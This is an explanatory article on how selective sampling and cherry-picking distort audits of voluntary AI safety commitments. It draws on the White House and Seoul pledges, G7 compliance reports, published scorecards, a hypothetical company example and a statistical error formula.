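# Selective sampling and cherry-picking in audits of voluntary AI safety commitments

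## What AI companies have promised and who checks it

In AI safety, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires an AI company to make. Companies have promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, protect them from theft, and let outsiders look for flaws. No regulator enforces most of these promises. To judge whether companies keep them, the public relies on scattered checks: the companies' own reports, researchers' scorecards, newspaper investigations, and the occasional audit inside a company.

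Checks on voluntary AI safety commitments usually cover only part of what a company promised, and whoever chooses that part often has a stake in the result. It may be the government or other body that organized the pledge, or whoever compiles the compliance report, which is usually the company itself and sometimes a journalist.

### The pledges

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and nine more companies had joined by the summer of 2024. They cover testing models before release, with help from outside experts; sharing information about risks with governments and other companies; protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft; making it easy for outsiders to report flaws; developing ways to mark AI-generated content; publishing what each model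 can and cannot do; researching risks to society; and building AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change. The White House did not set up a body to verify that companies kept these commitments. Anyone can check whether a company published a report on a model, but it is much harder to judge whether the company gave enough weight to research on societal risks.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul in May 2024. "Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May and added further organisations in February 2025. Companies from outside the United States also took part, including Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea, Zhipu AI in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The companies' central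 promise was to publish a safety framework, a policy on how each company assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

Some companies had a safety framework before the Seoul commitments. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists sixteen companies that agreed to the commitments at Seoul, four that joined later, and twelve with a published framework.

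A typical framework names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each and describes the safeguards the company must have in place once a model crosses it. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR surveyed commits the company to hold back a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

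Commitments differ across the twelve frameworks. METR found that all twelve include measures against the misuse of released models, nine include capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. All twelve also provide for revision, so a company's promises today may differ from those it made last year.

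Some of these commitments are becoming mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but leaves them considerable freedom over its contents.

The newest document that might count as a pledge is the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026. King Charles III met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with participants, as Constantin reported in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

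There are ten principles, and ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) gives them all:

- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- Prudence at the frontier is common sense, so capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm need rigorous testing.
- AI must serve people and the environment.
- Power brings responsibility, and individuals, companies and states must answer for how they use it.
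- Humans must stay responsible for the gravest decisions, such as those to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or freedom.
- The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
- AI can and should widen opportunities for fulfilling work.
- AI can and should extend the benefits of education to the young and the disadvantaged.

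An auditor could check compliance with the demand for rigorous testing. The ten principles contain fewer than ten commitments, though, because the statement that AI is an engine of progress is not a promise.

Press accounts disagree about who signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, and adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that the companies helped develop the guidelines, and WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* says only that representatives of four companies attended the launch. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*,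 states that the document has no list of signatories and creates no enforcement mechanism, but Faisal writes for a small technology site, and better confirmation is needed. The cautious reading is that people from six companies (the five named above and Amazon) worked on the text, and that it is unclear whether any company signed it. Without a list of signatories, an auditor cannot say whose conduct the principles cover.

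These accounts also do not mention any outside body that will check compliance. According to *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (Gibson, 2026), the aim is to set out values and limits against which "we might judge our choices", not to prescribe a regulatory system. In the same article, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, says it is up to engineers to put the principles into practice, with testing, verification and monitoring.

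### Three kinds of check

The easiest check is a company's report on itself. The company holds all the evidence, so it can describe things no outsider could find out, such as how many employees have access to the model weights. It also puts its name to the claims, and a specific claim could embarrass it later if it proves false. But a self-report shows little beyond what the company is willing to claim. If the report leaves out a commitment, a reader cannot tell whether the company broke it, forgot it, or kept it and thought it not worth mentioning.

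Outsiders can also score a company from public documents. METR, for example, found that twelve of the twenty companies that had promised to publish a framework had done so by December 2025. Such a check can show whether a document exists, when it appeared and what it commits the company to, and anyone can repeat it.

The scorer still has to make judgements. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists IBM and Samsung separately from the companies with published frameworks. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A scorer who accepted Samsung's document would count thirteen of twenty, or 65 per cent.

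Public documents are a poor basis for scoring commitments about what happens inside a company. By METR's count, eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures to secure model weights, but this doesn't show whether the companies have put those measures in place. METR itself warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its substance. For many commitments of this kind, the right verdict is "not determinable", meaning the evidence doesn't show whether the company kept or broke the commitment. Treating missing evidence as a breach may make secretive companies look worse than they are, while giving them the benefit of the doubt rewards secrecy.

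An audit with access to internal evidence can settle more questions than one based on published documents. The auditor reads test logs, release records and board minutes, and interviews staff. The auditor can then establish whether a safety test finished before the release date, which a published report may leave vague. But the company controls access, so it can withhold a record the auditor has no reason to think exists, and it may insist on approving what the auditor publishes. These audits also take far more time per commitment than reading published documents, so an auditor on a fixed budget will cover fewer commitments.

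Companies have said they will accept more oversight. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, though it describes them as intentions. On 3 December, the signatories of the White House Accord of September 2026, a separate voluntary agreement, promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

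### Where selection enters

Selection can distort a check when someone chooses which commitments to check, which evidence to examine for each, or which findings to publish. A hypothetical company shows how these distortions build up.

Larkmoor, an AI developer, has made ten pledges. Over the past year it released five models, and all ten pledges applied to it. An auditor checks the four pledges that Larkmoor's managers recommended as the most important.

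| Larkmoor's pledge | What Larkmoor did | Auditor's verdict | Larkmoor's published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a safety framework | Kept it | Kept | Kept |
| 2. Publish a report on the abilities and limits of each new model | Kept it | Kept | Kept |
| 3. Test each new model for help with biological weapons before release | Broke it (tested three of five) | Kept | Kept |
| 4. Give outside testers four weeks with each new model before release | Broke it (gave them one week) | Broken | No mention |
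| 5. Pay outsiders who report security flaws | Kept it | No check | No mention |
| 6. Restrict the model weights to named staff | Broke it | No check | No mention |
| 7. Repeat the risk tests six months after release | Broke it | No check | No mention |
| 8. Report serious incidents to the government within 15 days | Broke it | No check | No mention |
| 9. Run a confidential channel for staff concerns | Broke it | No check | No mention |
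| 10. Have the board review the framework every year | Broke it | No check | No mention |

The ten pledges form the commitment list, which is the complete, dated list of checkable commitments from which an audit selects. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame. The compliance rate is the share of applicable commitments that the company kept, and it can be interpreted only if the list is specified. Larkmoor kept three of the ten commitments on the full list, so its compliance rate is 30 per cent.

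The four pledges the auditor checked are a prioritised sample, meaning that someone chose them because they seemed important, convenient or favourable. Larkmoor in fact kept two of the four, or 50 per cent. The difference of 20 percentage points between this compliance rate and the rate for the whole list is selection bias, the gap that arises from how someone chose the pledges to check. It would remain even if the auditor had judged all four pledges perfectly.

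For its pledge on biological weapons, Larkmoor gave the auditor genuine, thorough test reports for three models. The auditor never asked how many models the company had released, and judged the pledge kept. This raised the apparent rate of kept pledges to three of four, or 75 per cent.

The contract let Larkmoor decide which findings to publish, and Larkmoor left out the one about outside testers. The three remaining findings were favourable, so the summary suggests that the company kept every pledge the auditor examined, although it kept only 30 per cent of the pledges on the full list.

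Selection can also make a company look worse than it is. Suppose a journalist hears complaints from Larkmoor's staff and investigates the pledges on outside testers, model weights, repeat tests and the confidential channel. Larkmoor broke all four, and the journalist's accurate article implies a compliance rate of zero.

One way to avoid bias in choosing which commitments to check is to draw a probability sample, in which each commitment has a known, nonzero chance of being picked at random. Drawing four of Larkmoor's ten pledges from a hat would give each pledge a 40 per cent chance. The four drawn could still be unrepresentative, but neither Larkmoor nor the journalist could influence the choice, and a statistician could estimate the likely size of the error. Even with a random draw, however, two models would still have been missing from the test reports, and Larkmoor would have left out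 the same finding.

Auditors still have sensible reasons to prioritise some commitments. Someone worried about biological weapons wants to know whether Larkmoor tests for them, not whether it has a good channel for staff complaints. A check of the prioritised commitments is enough to answer that question, provided the auditor gets the evidence right. It becomes a problem when readers treat the result as a verdict on the company's promises in general, because the commitments checked may not be representative of the rest.

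A company that keeps the promises people check might also keep the others. The same managers and staff are responsible for many of a company's promises, and a company that takes trouble over the demanding ones may well be conscientious about the rest. But a company that can guess which promises people will check has reason to put its effort there and neglect the others. The promises that are easiest to check are also often easier to keep, because the company only has to publish a document once, while a promise to repeat a test every six months requires continuing work. Which of these tendencies is stronger will differ between companies. Finding out which is stronger at Larkmoor would require checking some of its other six pledges, because the verdicts on the four checked ones can't show this.

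## How existing checks chose the commitments they examined

To judge a check that covers only some commitments, a reader needs to know who chose them and from what list. Only one of the checks described here has detailed written rules for choosing commitments, and it covers governments, not AI companies. The G7 Research Group, which runs it, faces the same problem as an AI auditor on a larger scale, because leaders make far more promises at each summit than its analysts can check.

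### Checks that follow a host's priorities

The G7 Research Group is a network of scholars and students centred on the University of Toronto. Every year its volunteers check whether the G7's members (seven large democracies and the European Union) have done what their leaders promised at the last summit.

*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of the 148 commitments, or 14 per cent, that leaders made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Analysts searched public documents and news coverage for what each member had done in the year after the summit. They gave +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for no compliance or for acting against the commitment. They then converted the scores to percentages, so that −1 became 0 per cent and 0 became 50 per cent. The average was +0.61, or 80 per cent. This figure measures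 the average degree of compliance, not the share of commitments kept. A government that partly complied with all 20 commitments would score 50 per cent without fully keeping any of them.

For the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the group again checked 20 commitments, this time out of 469 (4 per cent). The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) put average compliance at 92 per cent.

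Governments may have become less reliable between the two summits, but the group also checked different promises. The 2025 set included three commitments on quantum technology and one to draw up a roadmap for critical minerals markets, while the 2024 set covered neither subject. The roadmap commitment scored 31 per cent, the lowest figure in either year. Other commitments in the 2025 set scored as high as 100 per cent, so the average depends a good deal on which 20 the group picks.

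The G7 Research Group's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* describes how the group chooses which commitments to check. The group first decides how many it can check, given the number of volunteers and the information they can get. Its leaders, student leaders and colleagues at partner institutions then select and rank the commitments they consider a priority, and may invite other parties, such as charities, to take part. The chosen set should capture the essence of the summit "in a reasonably representative way". The group also warns that civil society and government bodies may tend to choose commitments that reflect their own interests.

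Fifteen primary criteria guide the choice. Some concern a commitment's importance to the summit and to the world. Others spread the sample across themes, documents and subjects. The selectors should take at least two commitments from each of the summit's priority themes, at least one from each document that contains commitments, and at least one from each of twelve traditional subjects, such as trade, energy and terrorism. Each document's share of the sample should roughly match its share of all the commitments. The selectors should also consider comparisons with past years and the next host's themes, if announced.

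After applying these, the selectors turn to the secondary criteria, which are mostly practical. They may ask whether a government could comply within the year, whether reliable information exists, and whether the group already has guidelines for interpreting that kind of commitment. Finally, under the tertiary criteria, they can consider what scientists, other experts and ministries in the host country regard as significant.

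An auditor of AI companies could borrow several of these rules, but they produce a prioritised sample, so nobody can calculate from the 20 scores how far 80 per cent is likely to be from the figure for all 148 commitments. The rules also leave the selectors a lot of freedom, because a sample of 20 cannot always satisfy all fifteen criteria.

Some of the criteria probably raise the score. Commitments that a government can meet within a year are likely to be easier to keep. Favoring well-documented commitments probably also raises the score, because the group counts a commitment as broken when its analysts find no evidence either way, which rarely happens with well-documented ones. Favoring important commitments could raise or lower the score, since governments may try harder to keep them but may also find them harder to keep.

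The host's views formally come last in the selection, but its priorities affect the selection much earlier because the host strongly influences the summit's themes. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026) explain in *G7 France* that the 2025 selection reflected both the distribution of subjects and "the core priorities of Canada's presidency". Canada could have benefited by putting forward themes on which it was already acting, but the scores give little sign of this. It scored 93 per cent in the year it hosted and 95 per cent the year before, when Italy hosted.

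The group publishes interim scores about halfway through the year, so governments can also learn which commitments it is checking while they still have time to act. Between the interim and final reports on the 2025 summit, average compliance rose from 75 to 80 per cent. Some rise is to be expected when governments have five more months to act. The group did not check the other 128 commitments, so its reports do not show whether compliance with those rose as much.

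### What the G7 sample left out on AI

The full list of commitments is available only on request, but John Kirton, who directs the group, has published the AI part, so readers can see what the selectors passed over. His *G7 AI Governance* (2025) lists 47 commitments from the 2025 leaders' statement on AI and 21 from their statement on quantum technology.

Quantum technology accounted for 14 per cent of all the summit's commitments and 15 per cent of the sample, much as the rule on documents requires. The AI statement accounted for 32 per cent of the commitments but only 15 per cent of the sample. A proportional sample would have included about six of its commitments, but the selectors chose three: to help poorer countries close digital divides, to keep funding programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and to use AI in energy systems and supply chains.

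Kirton marks eight of the 47 AI commitments as recognising risks, and none of the eight was among those the group checked. This is weak evidence of cherry-picking, because three commitments drawn at random from the 47 would miss all eight about 56 per cent of the time. The selectors also had very little on AI safety to leave out. The eight commitments are mild; for example, one is to drive the adoption of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", and another is to help small businesses adopt AI that respects personal data. The G7 leaders' full statement contains no promise to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, or to make companies do so.

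In 2024, leaders promised to deepen coordination between their national AI institutes and offices, to work towards a shared understanding of risk management and advance international standards. They also promised to build on the results of the Seoul summit. The group checked neither promise. From the 25 commitments on Kirton's list for that year, it checked one about equal opportunities at work and one about digital divides, and both scored 94 per cent. A reader who saw these scores under the heading of AI would not learn whether governments had cooperated on its risks.

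It is easy to read too much into such scores, as Kirton himself does. He reports that G7 members have complied with AI commitments at an average of 92 per cent since 2018, and concludes that governments go home and do what their leaders promised. But the average covers only four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders made at the summits of 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, one from each summit. Twenty-four of the 32 came from 2018, and Kirton counts 21 of those as dealing with risks. The group checked one of the 24, about retraining workers. Members may have complied just as well with the other 28 commitments, but four scores from a prioritised sample are weak evidence for a general claim about what governments do.

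### When the host writes the list

A host can shape a check more directly by writing the list that assessors use. On 27 October 2023, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 practices in nine categories that it thought companies building the most capable models should follow. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request.

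Fifteen researchers and other experts then compared the policies with the practices, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, published the result. According to *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it might have met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82 per cent, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75 each, OpenAI with 74, Amazon with 58 and Meta with 48.

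The reviewers covered all 42 practices on the government's list, so there is no selection bias relative to that list. But the companies had not promised to follow it, so the scores don't show that Anthropic broke 18 per cent of its promises or that Meta broke half. They are useful as a measure of how closely each company's published policy matched what one government wanted.

The scores also depend on how the government worded its list. Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, so the reviewers suspected it was too vague. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly if serious misuse occurred. A list with more vague items would have raised every company's score without any change in what the companies did. Misreading the list also lowered scores. Anthropic lost most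 of its points on the practices for training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users.

The points system scores vague policies fairly generously. A company that might have met every practice, but did not clearly meet any, would score 50 per cent, slightly more than Meta did. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and invited others to criticise it.

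### Checks that rely on companies' answers

Even when someone asks a company about every commitment it made, the company decides what to say about each one. In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each of the eight commitments. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers.

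According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, her article found that companies were doing more to test their models for flaws and to mark AI-generated content, but that it was unclear whether they would have done so anyway. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the article too, and adds that it found less evidence of progress on sharing information, reporting by outsiders and public reporting.

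The choice of companies can also bias a check like this. Wang and colleagues later scored all 16 signatories. The original seven averaged 69 per cent, against 53 per cent for the whole group, so asking only the seven would probably give too favourable a view of signatories in general. Inflection, the company that did not reply, scored 37 per cent, by far the lowest of the seven. Companies with little progress to report have less reason to reply, although one case is weak evidence that they reply less often.

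The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried to get more systematic answers in December 2024 by writing to companies that had signed the White House commitments, the AI Elections Accord of February 2024, or both. The accord concerns deceptive AI content in elections. The Center asked each company to address every numbered commitment and describe specific actions, with links to public evidence. It planned to assess the companies using these replies and statements they had already made, so nearly all the evidence would come from the companies.

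The replies varied a lot. Schrantz (2025), who answered for Amazon, wrote a general statement that did not go through the commitments by number. On security, she described how Amazon encrypts its customers' data but did not mention model weights, which the White House commitment on security is meant to protect. She did not mention elections either, although Amazon had signed the accord. Arm, which designs chips, wrote only about technology for tracing where digital content comes from. That may have been reasonable, since some of the accord's other commitments may not have applied to a chip designer, but Arm did not explain this. ElevenLabs, which makes speech-generation software, sent a link to its own update on election preparations.

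Google's reply, which the Center published along with Schrantz's, went through the White House commitments one by one, as the Center had asked, but Google chose what to put under each. Under the commitment to share information about dangers with governments and other companies, Google listed its signing of the Seoul commitments, which does not show that it had shared anything. Under the commitment on model weights, Google described its security framework and an industry coalition it had helped to start. That commitment also calls for safeguards against insiders, but Google did not mention these. Readers can notice the omission only because Google quoted the commitment above its answer.

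The G7 has a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, named after the Hiroshima process that its leaders launched in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a standing framework through which companies report how they follow the code. Participation is voluntary, so a company decides whether to report and which of its activities to describe. According to Kirton's list, G7 leaders also promised in 2024 to develop a brand for organisations that take part. The brand would show customers that a company had joined the reporting framework, which is much weaker evidence of its conduct than an independent check would be.

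Self-reports can mislead even when every fact in them is true, because the company also decides what counts as keeping the promise. Wang and colleagues read the self-reports that eight signatories had published and sometimes disagreed with them. Meta claimed to have kept its commitment to share information by publishing material on what its models could and couldn't do. Wang and colleagues credited this as public reporting, but thought that sharing information with governments and other companies had to go beyond what was public. Salesforce cited its programme that pays people who report security flaws, but didn't specify whether the programme covered its AI systems.

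Wang and colleagues viewed Anthropic's approach more favorably. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists all its commitments and links each one to what the company has done. The page is a self-report, and the researchers note that it doesn't show whether Anthropic met their standards, but it gives anyone checking the company's claims a place to start.

### Checks by outside assessors

Outside assessors have no stake in making a company look good, but journalists and critics have their own reasons for choosing some promises over others. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a July 2024 article on an AI news site, concentrates on a few items, including bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) and tests of whether a model can copy itself. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed internal tests of its GPT-4o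 model into a single week.

The companies do badly on these items. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-copying, which the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

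Stein-Perlman also thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly, which is a much milder judgment than the headline. The examples are newsworthy because companies seemed to fall short on them, as with the pledges the journalist investigated at Larkmoor. The article does include his overall view, but most people will remember the headline and the examples.

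The article also shows how much a verdict depends on interpretation. Stein-Perlman counts OpenAI's limited bug bounty among the failures, but says the promise is so vague that a bounty excluding many model problems arguably complies. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. Their evidence runs to the end of 2024, so OpenAI may have done more by then, but a more lenient reading of the promise could explain the difference equally well.

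Stein-Perlman was also one of the reviewers who scored companies against the UK government's list in 2023. Few people do this work, so checks published under different names may share assessors and therefore judgements. When they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between checks by different people.

Two advocacy groups run their own scorecards. The Midas Project's tracker follows the Seoul commitments, so the list of commitments existed before the assessors began. The Future of Life Institute grades companies in its AI Safety Index on indicators it selects, including things the companies never promised to do. A company can therefore get a poor grade without having broken a commitment.

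### Scoring the whole list

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on all eight White House commitments, which makes their study the most useful one for learning what a partial check would miss.

The White House commitments do not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

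The team used only evidence that companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They searched by hand and with a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search service. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and no point otherwise. A zero may therefore mean that the company broke the promise, or only that it published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything.

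Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than that suggests, because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The disagreements came partly from vague wording in the commitments and partly from differences in how much detail companies published. A single assessor could easily have produced noticeably different scores from the same documents.

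The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed only in July 2024, five months before the evidence cut-off, came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, though these companies also had slightly more time to publish evidence.

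Differences between the commitments were even larger:

| White House commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing models for flaws | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% (17% in the text) |

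A journalist who checked only content marking and public reporting would have written a very different article from one who checked only model weights and bug bounties, and both could have been accurate. Model weights and bug bounties are also where companies have the most reason to stay silent or have published the least, so some of the difference between the articles may reflect missing evidence rather than worse conduct.

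Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as both 17 and 23 per cent, because Palantir scores zero in the paper's text and 100 per cent in its tables. The 92 per cent average for content marking is too high, because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of those companies got full marks for a promise that did not apply to them. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

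Scores on individual indicators show that a company can keep one part of a commitment and not another. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly, and only they got the point for sharing information with the government. An auditor who checked only forum membership would have examined the easiest part of this commitment and found that every company complied.

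The team covered all eight commitments but still chose what to check within them. It made indicators from four of the five promises on risks to society, leaving out a general promise to manage risks proactively. For indicators about models, it looked only at each company's flagship, although the commitments may cover others. A company that tested its best-known model carefully and neglected the rest would do well on these indicators, much as Larkmoor did with its three test reports.

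Commitments with more indicators also count for more in a company's overall score. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators and bug bounties have two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much. When each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average company scores 49 per cent instead of 53. Neither figure is the correct one, and the difference, though small, comes entirely from how the team divided the text.

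Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for helpful steps even when its other actions worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations. A stricter team could have withheld the point because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

### Selected and unselected commitments

None of these checks compares compliance on selected commitments with compliance on those left out. The closest is a comparison Kirton added to the G7 Research Group's manual in March 2026. Using the interim scores, he sorted the 20 prioritised commitments from the 2025 summit by ambition. The 12 ambitious ones averaged 78 per cent. He gives 35 per cent for the other eight and interprets it as their real compliance, but he had halved their scores to penalise their lack of ambition. Their actual average was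 about 70 per cent. Even with the right figures, the comparison can't show how governments did on the other 128 commitments, because all 20 come from the same prioritised sample.

According to Kirton's figures for the 1996 summit in Lyon, ambitious commitments made up 51 per cent of everything leaders promised, but 57 per cent of the 21 commitments that analysts checked. They scored higher than the other checked commitments, so selection may have raised that year's average slightly. However, Kirton did not score the unselected commitments, which may have differed in many ways besides ambition.

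A direct test would need scores for both the selected and unselected items on one list. The data Wang and colleagues released come closest, because anyone can average the scores for a few of the eight commitments and compare the result with the average for all eight.

| Check | Who chose the items | What the check covered | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Research Group on the 2025 summit (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen) | The group and its partners, partly by the host's priorities | 20 of 148 government commitments | Public documents and news coverage | 80% average compliance |
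| G7 Research Group on the 2024 summit (Rudolph and MacKellar) | The group and its partners | 20 of 469 government commitments | Public documents and news coverage | 92% average compliance |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | The UK government, which wrote the list | All 42 recommended practices, for six companies | Policies that the companies published | From 48% (Meta) to 82% (Anthropic) |
| *MIT Technology Review* | The journalist asked about all eight White House commitments; companies chose what to report | Seven companies, of which six replied | Company answers and researchers' comments | More testing and content marking; less evidence on sharing information |
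| Brennan Center requests | The Center asked about every numbered commitment; companies chose what to address | The White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord | Company replies and earlier statements | Replies ranged from a list by commitment to a single topic |
| Transformer | A journalist and the people interviewed | A few parts of the White House commitments | Interviews, a company reply and press reports | Most commitments technically met, often weakly |
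| Wang and colleagues | No selection among the eight White House commitments | 30 indicators, for 16 companies | Documents that the companies published by the end of 2024 | 53% on average, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |

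## Calculating how far a partial check can mislead

Wang and colleagues scored all eight White House commitments, so a reader can calculate from their data how far off a check of only some of them would have been. The error is the average score for the chosen commitments minus the overall average of 53 per cent.

### Two partial checks of the same companies

Suppose a checker looks only at content marking and public reporting. Content marking has four indicators and public reporting has seven, so the 16 companies have 64 scores on content marking and 112 on public reporting. They earned 59 and 72 points respectively, a total of 131 out of 176, or 74 per cent. Even with every score left unchanged, the checker would overstate overall compliance by about 21 percentage points.

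A second checker looks only at model weights and bug bounties. The published figure for model weights needs correcting first. The paper's table gives 22.9 per cent, or 11 points out of 48, but according to its text, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The other five could then have earned at most two of their three points each, for a total of ten points, or 20.8 per cent. The discrepancy comes from Palantir, which Wang and colleagues gave three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. With Palantir at zero, as in the paper's text, the companies earned 8 points out of 48, or 17 per cent.

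They also earned 11 points out of 32 for bug bounties. The second checker would find 19 points out of 80, or 24 per cent, which is 29 percentage points below the overall average of 53 per cent. With Palantir's default points, the checker's figure would be 27.5 per cent, and the overall average would still round to 53. The two checkers' results are the highest and lowest that a check of any two commitments could give.

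Both results count some promises that did not apply to the company concerned, such as content marking by companies without audio or image models. Without these, the figures are about 69 per cent for the first pair, 25 per cent for the second and 50 per cent overall. The gaps from the overall figure shrink to 19 and 25 points, still enough to support opposite headlines.

The choice of commitments also changes the ranking. OpenAI had the highest overall score across all 30 indicators, but on the first checker's eleven indicators it would be joint sixth, behind Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia. IBM and Nvidia scored only 53 and 50 per cent overall.

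### What determines the size of the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks the error of any such average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error here is the selection bias.

- **f** is the fraction of the list that the auditor checked. The square root is zero when the auditor checks everything and grows as the fraction shrinks.
- **σ** is the standard deviation of compliance across the list, a measure of how much the outcomes vary. If each commitment is either kept or broken and the true compliance rate is p, then σ = √(p(1 − p)). It is largest, at 0.5, when the company kept half its commitments. It is zero when the company kept all or none of them, since any sample would then give the right answer.
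- **ρ** is the correlation, across the whole list, between whether the auditor selected a commitment and whether the company kept it. It is positive when kept commitments were likelier to end up in the sample, and the check then overstates compliance. When it is negative, the check understates it.

Larkmoor, the hypothetical company with ten pledges, shows how the formula works. The auditor checked four of the ten, so f is 0.4 and the square root is √(0.6/0.4), or 1.22. Larkmoor kept three of the ten, so σ is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46. It kept two of the four checked pledges but only one of the six others, so ρ is about 0.36. Multiplying 1.22, 0.46 and 0.36 gives 0.20, which is the 20 percentage points of selection bias in that example.

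The formula is exact however the auditor chose the commitments, but it assumes that the verdicts are right. Larkmoor's auditor wrongly judged that the pledge on biological weapons had been kept, an error in addition to the 20 points. Accountants call the risk of such mistakes nonsampling risk. Under *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), it includes the risk that an auditor examines every item and still misses a misstatement.

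An auditor who has checked only part of a list cannot know ρ. As Meng points out, the sample contains no direct information about it, because every item in the sample was selected. Calculating ρ requires the true rate for the whole list, which is what the sample was meant to estimate. The auditor can only try plausible values, perhaps taken from similar lists that someone has checked in full.

For the two partial checks of the White House commitments, ρ is about 0.33 for the favourable pair and −0.26 for the unfavourable one, with each of the 480 scores counted as an item. These pairs were deliberately chosen as the best and worst. A selector with milder preferences would produce a ρ closer to zero.

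As an illustration, we can assume ρ = 0.1 and a true compliance rate of 60 per cent for lists as long as those from the last two G7 summits that the G7 Research Group has assessed. Nobody has measured ρ or the true compliance rate for the G7.

| | 20 of 148 checked | 20 of 469 checked |
|---|---|---|
| √((1 − f)/f) | 2.53 | 4.74 |
| Error if ρ = 0.1 | 12 points | 23 points |
| Typical error of a random draw, in either direction | 10 points | 11 points |
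| Largest possible ρ | 0.32 | 0.17 |
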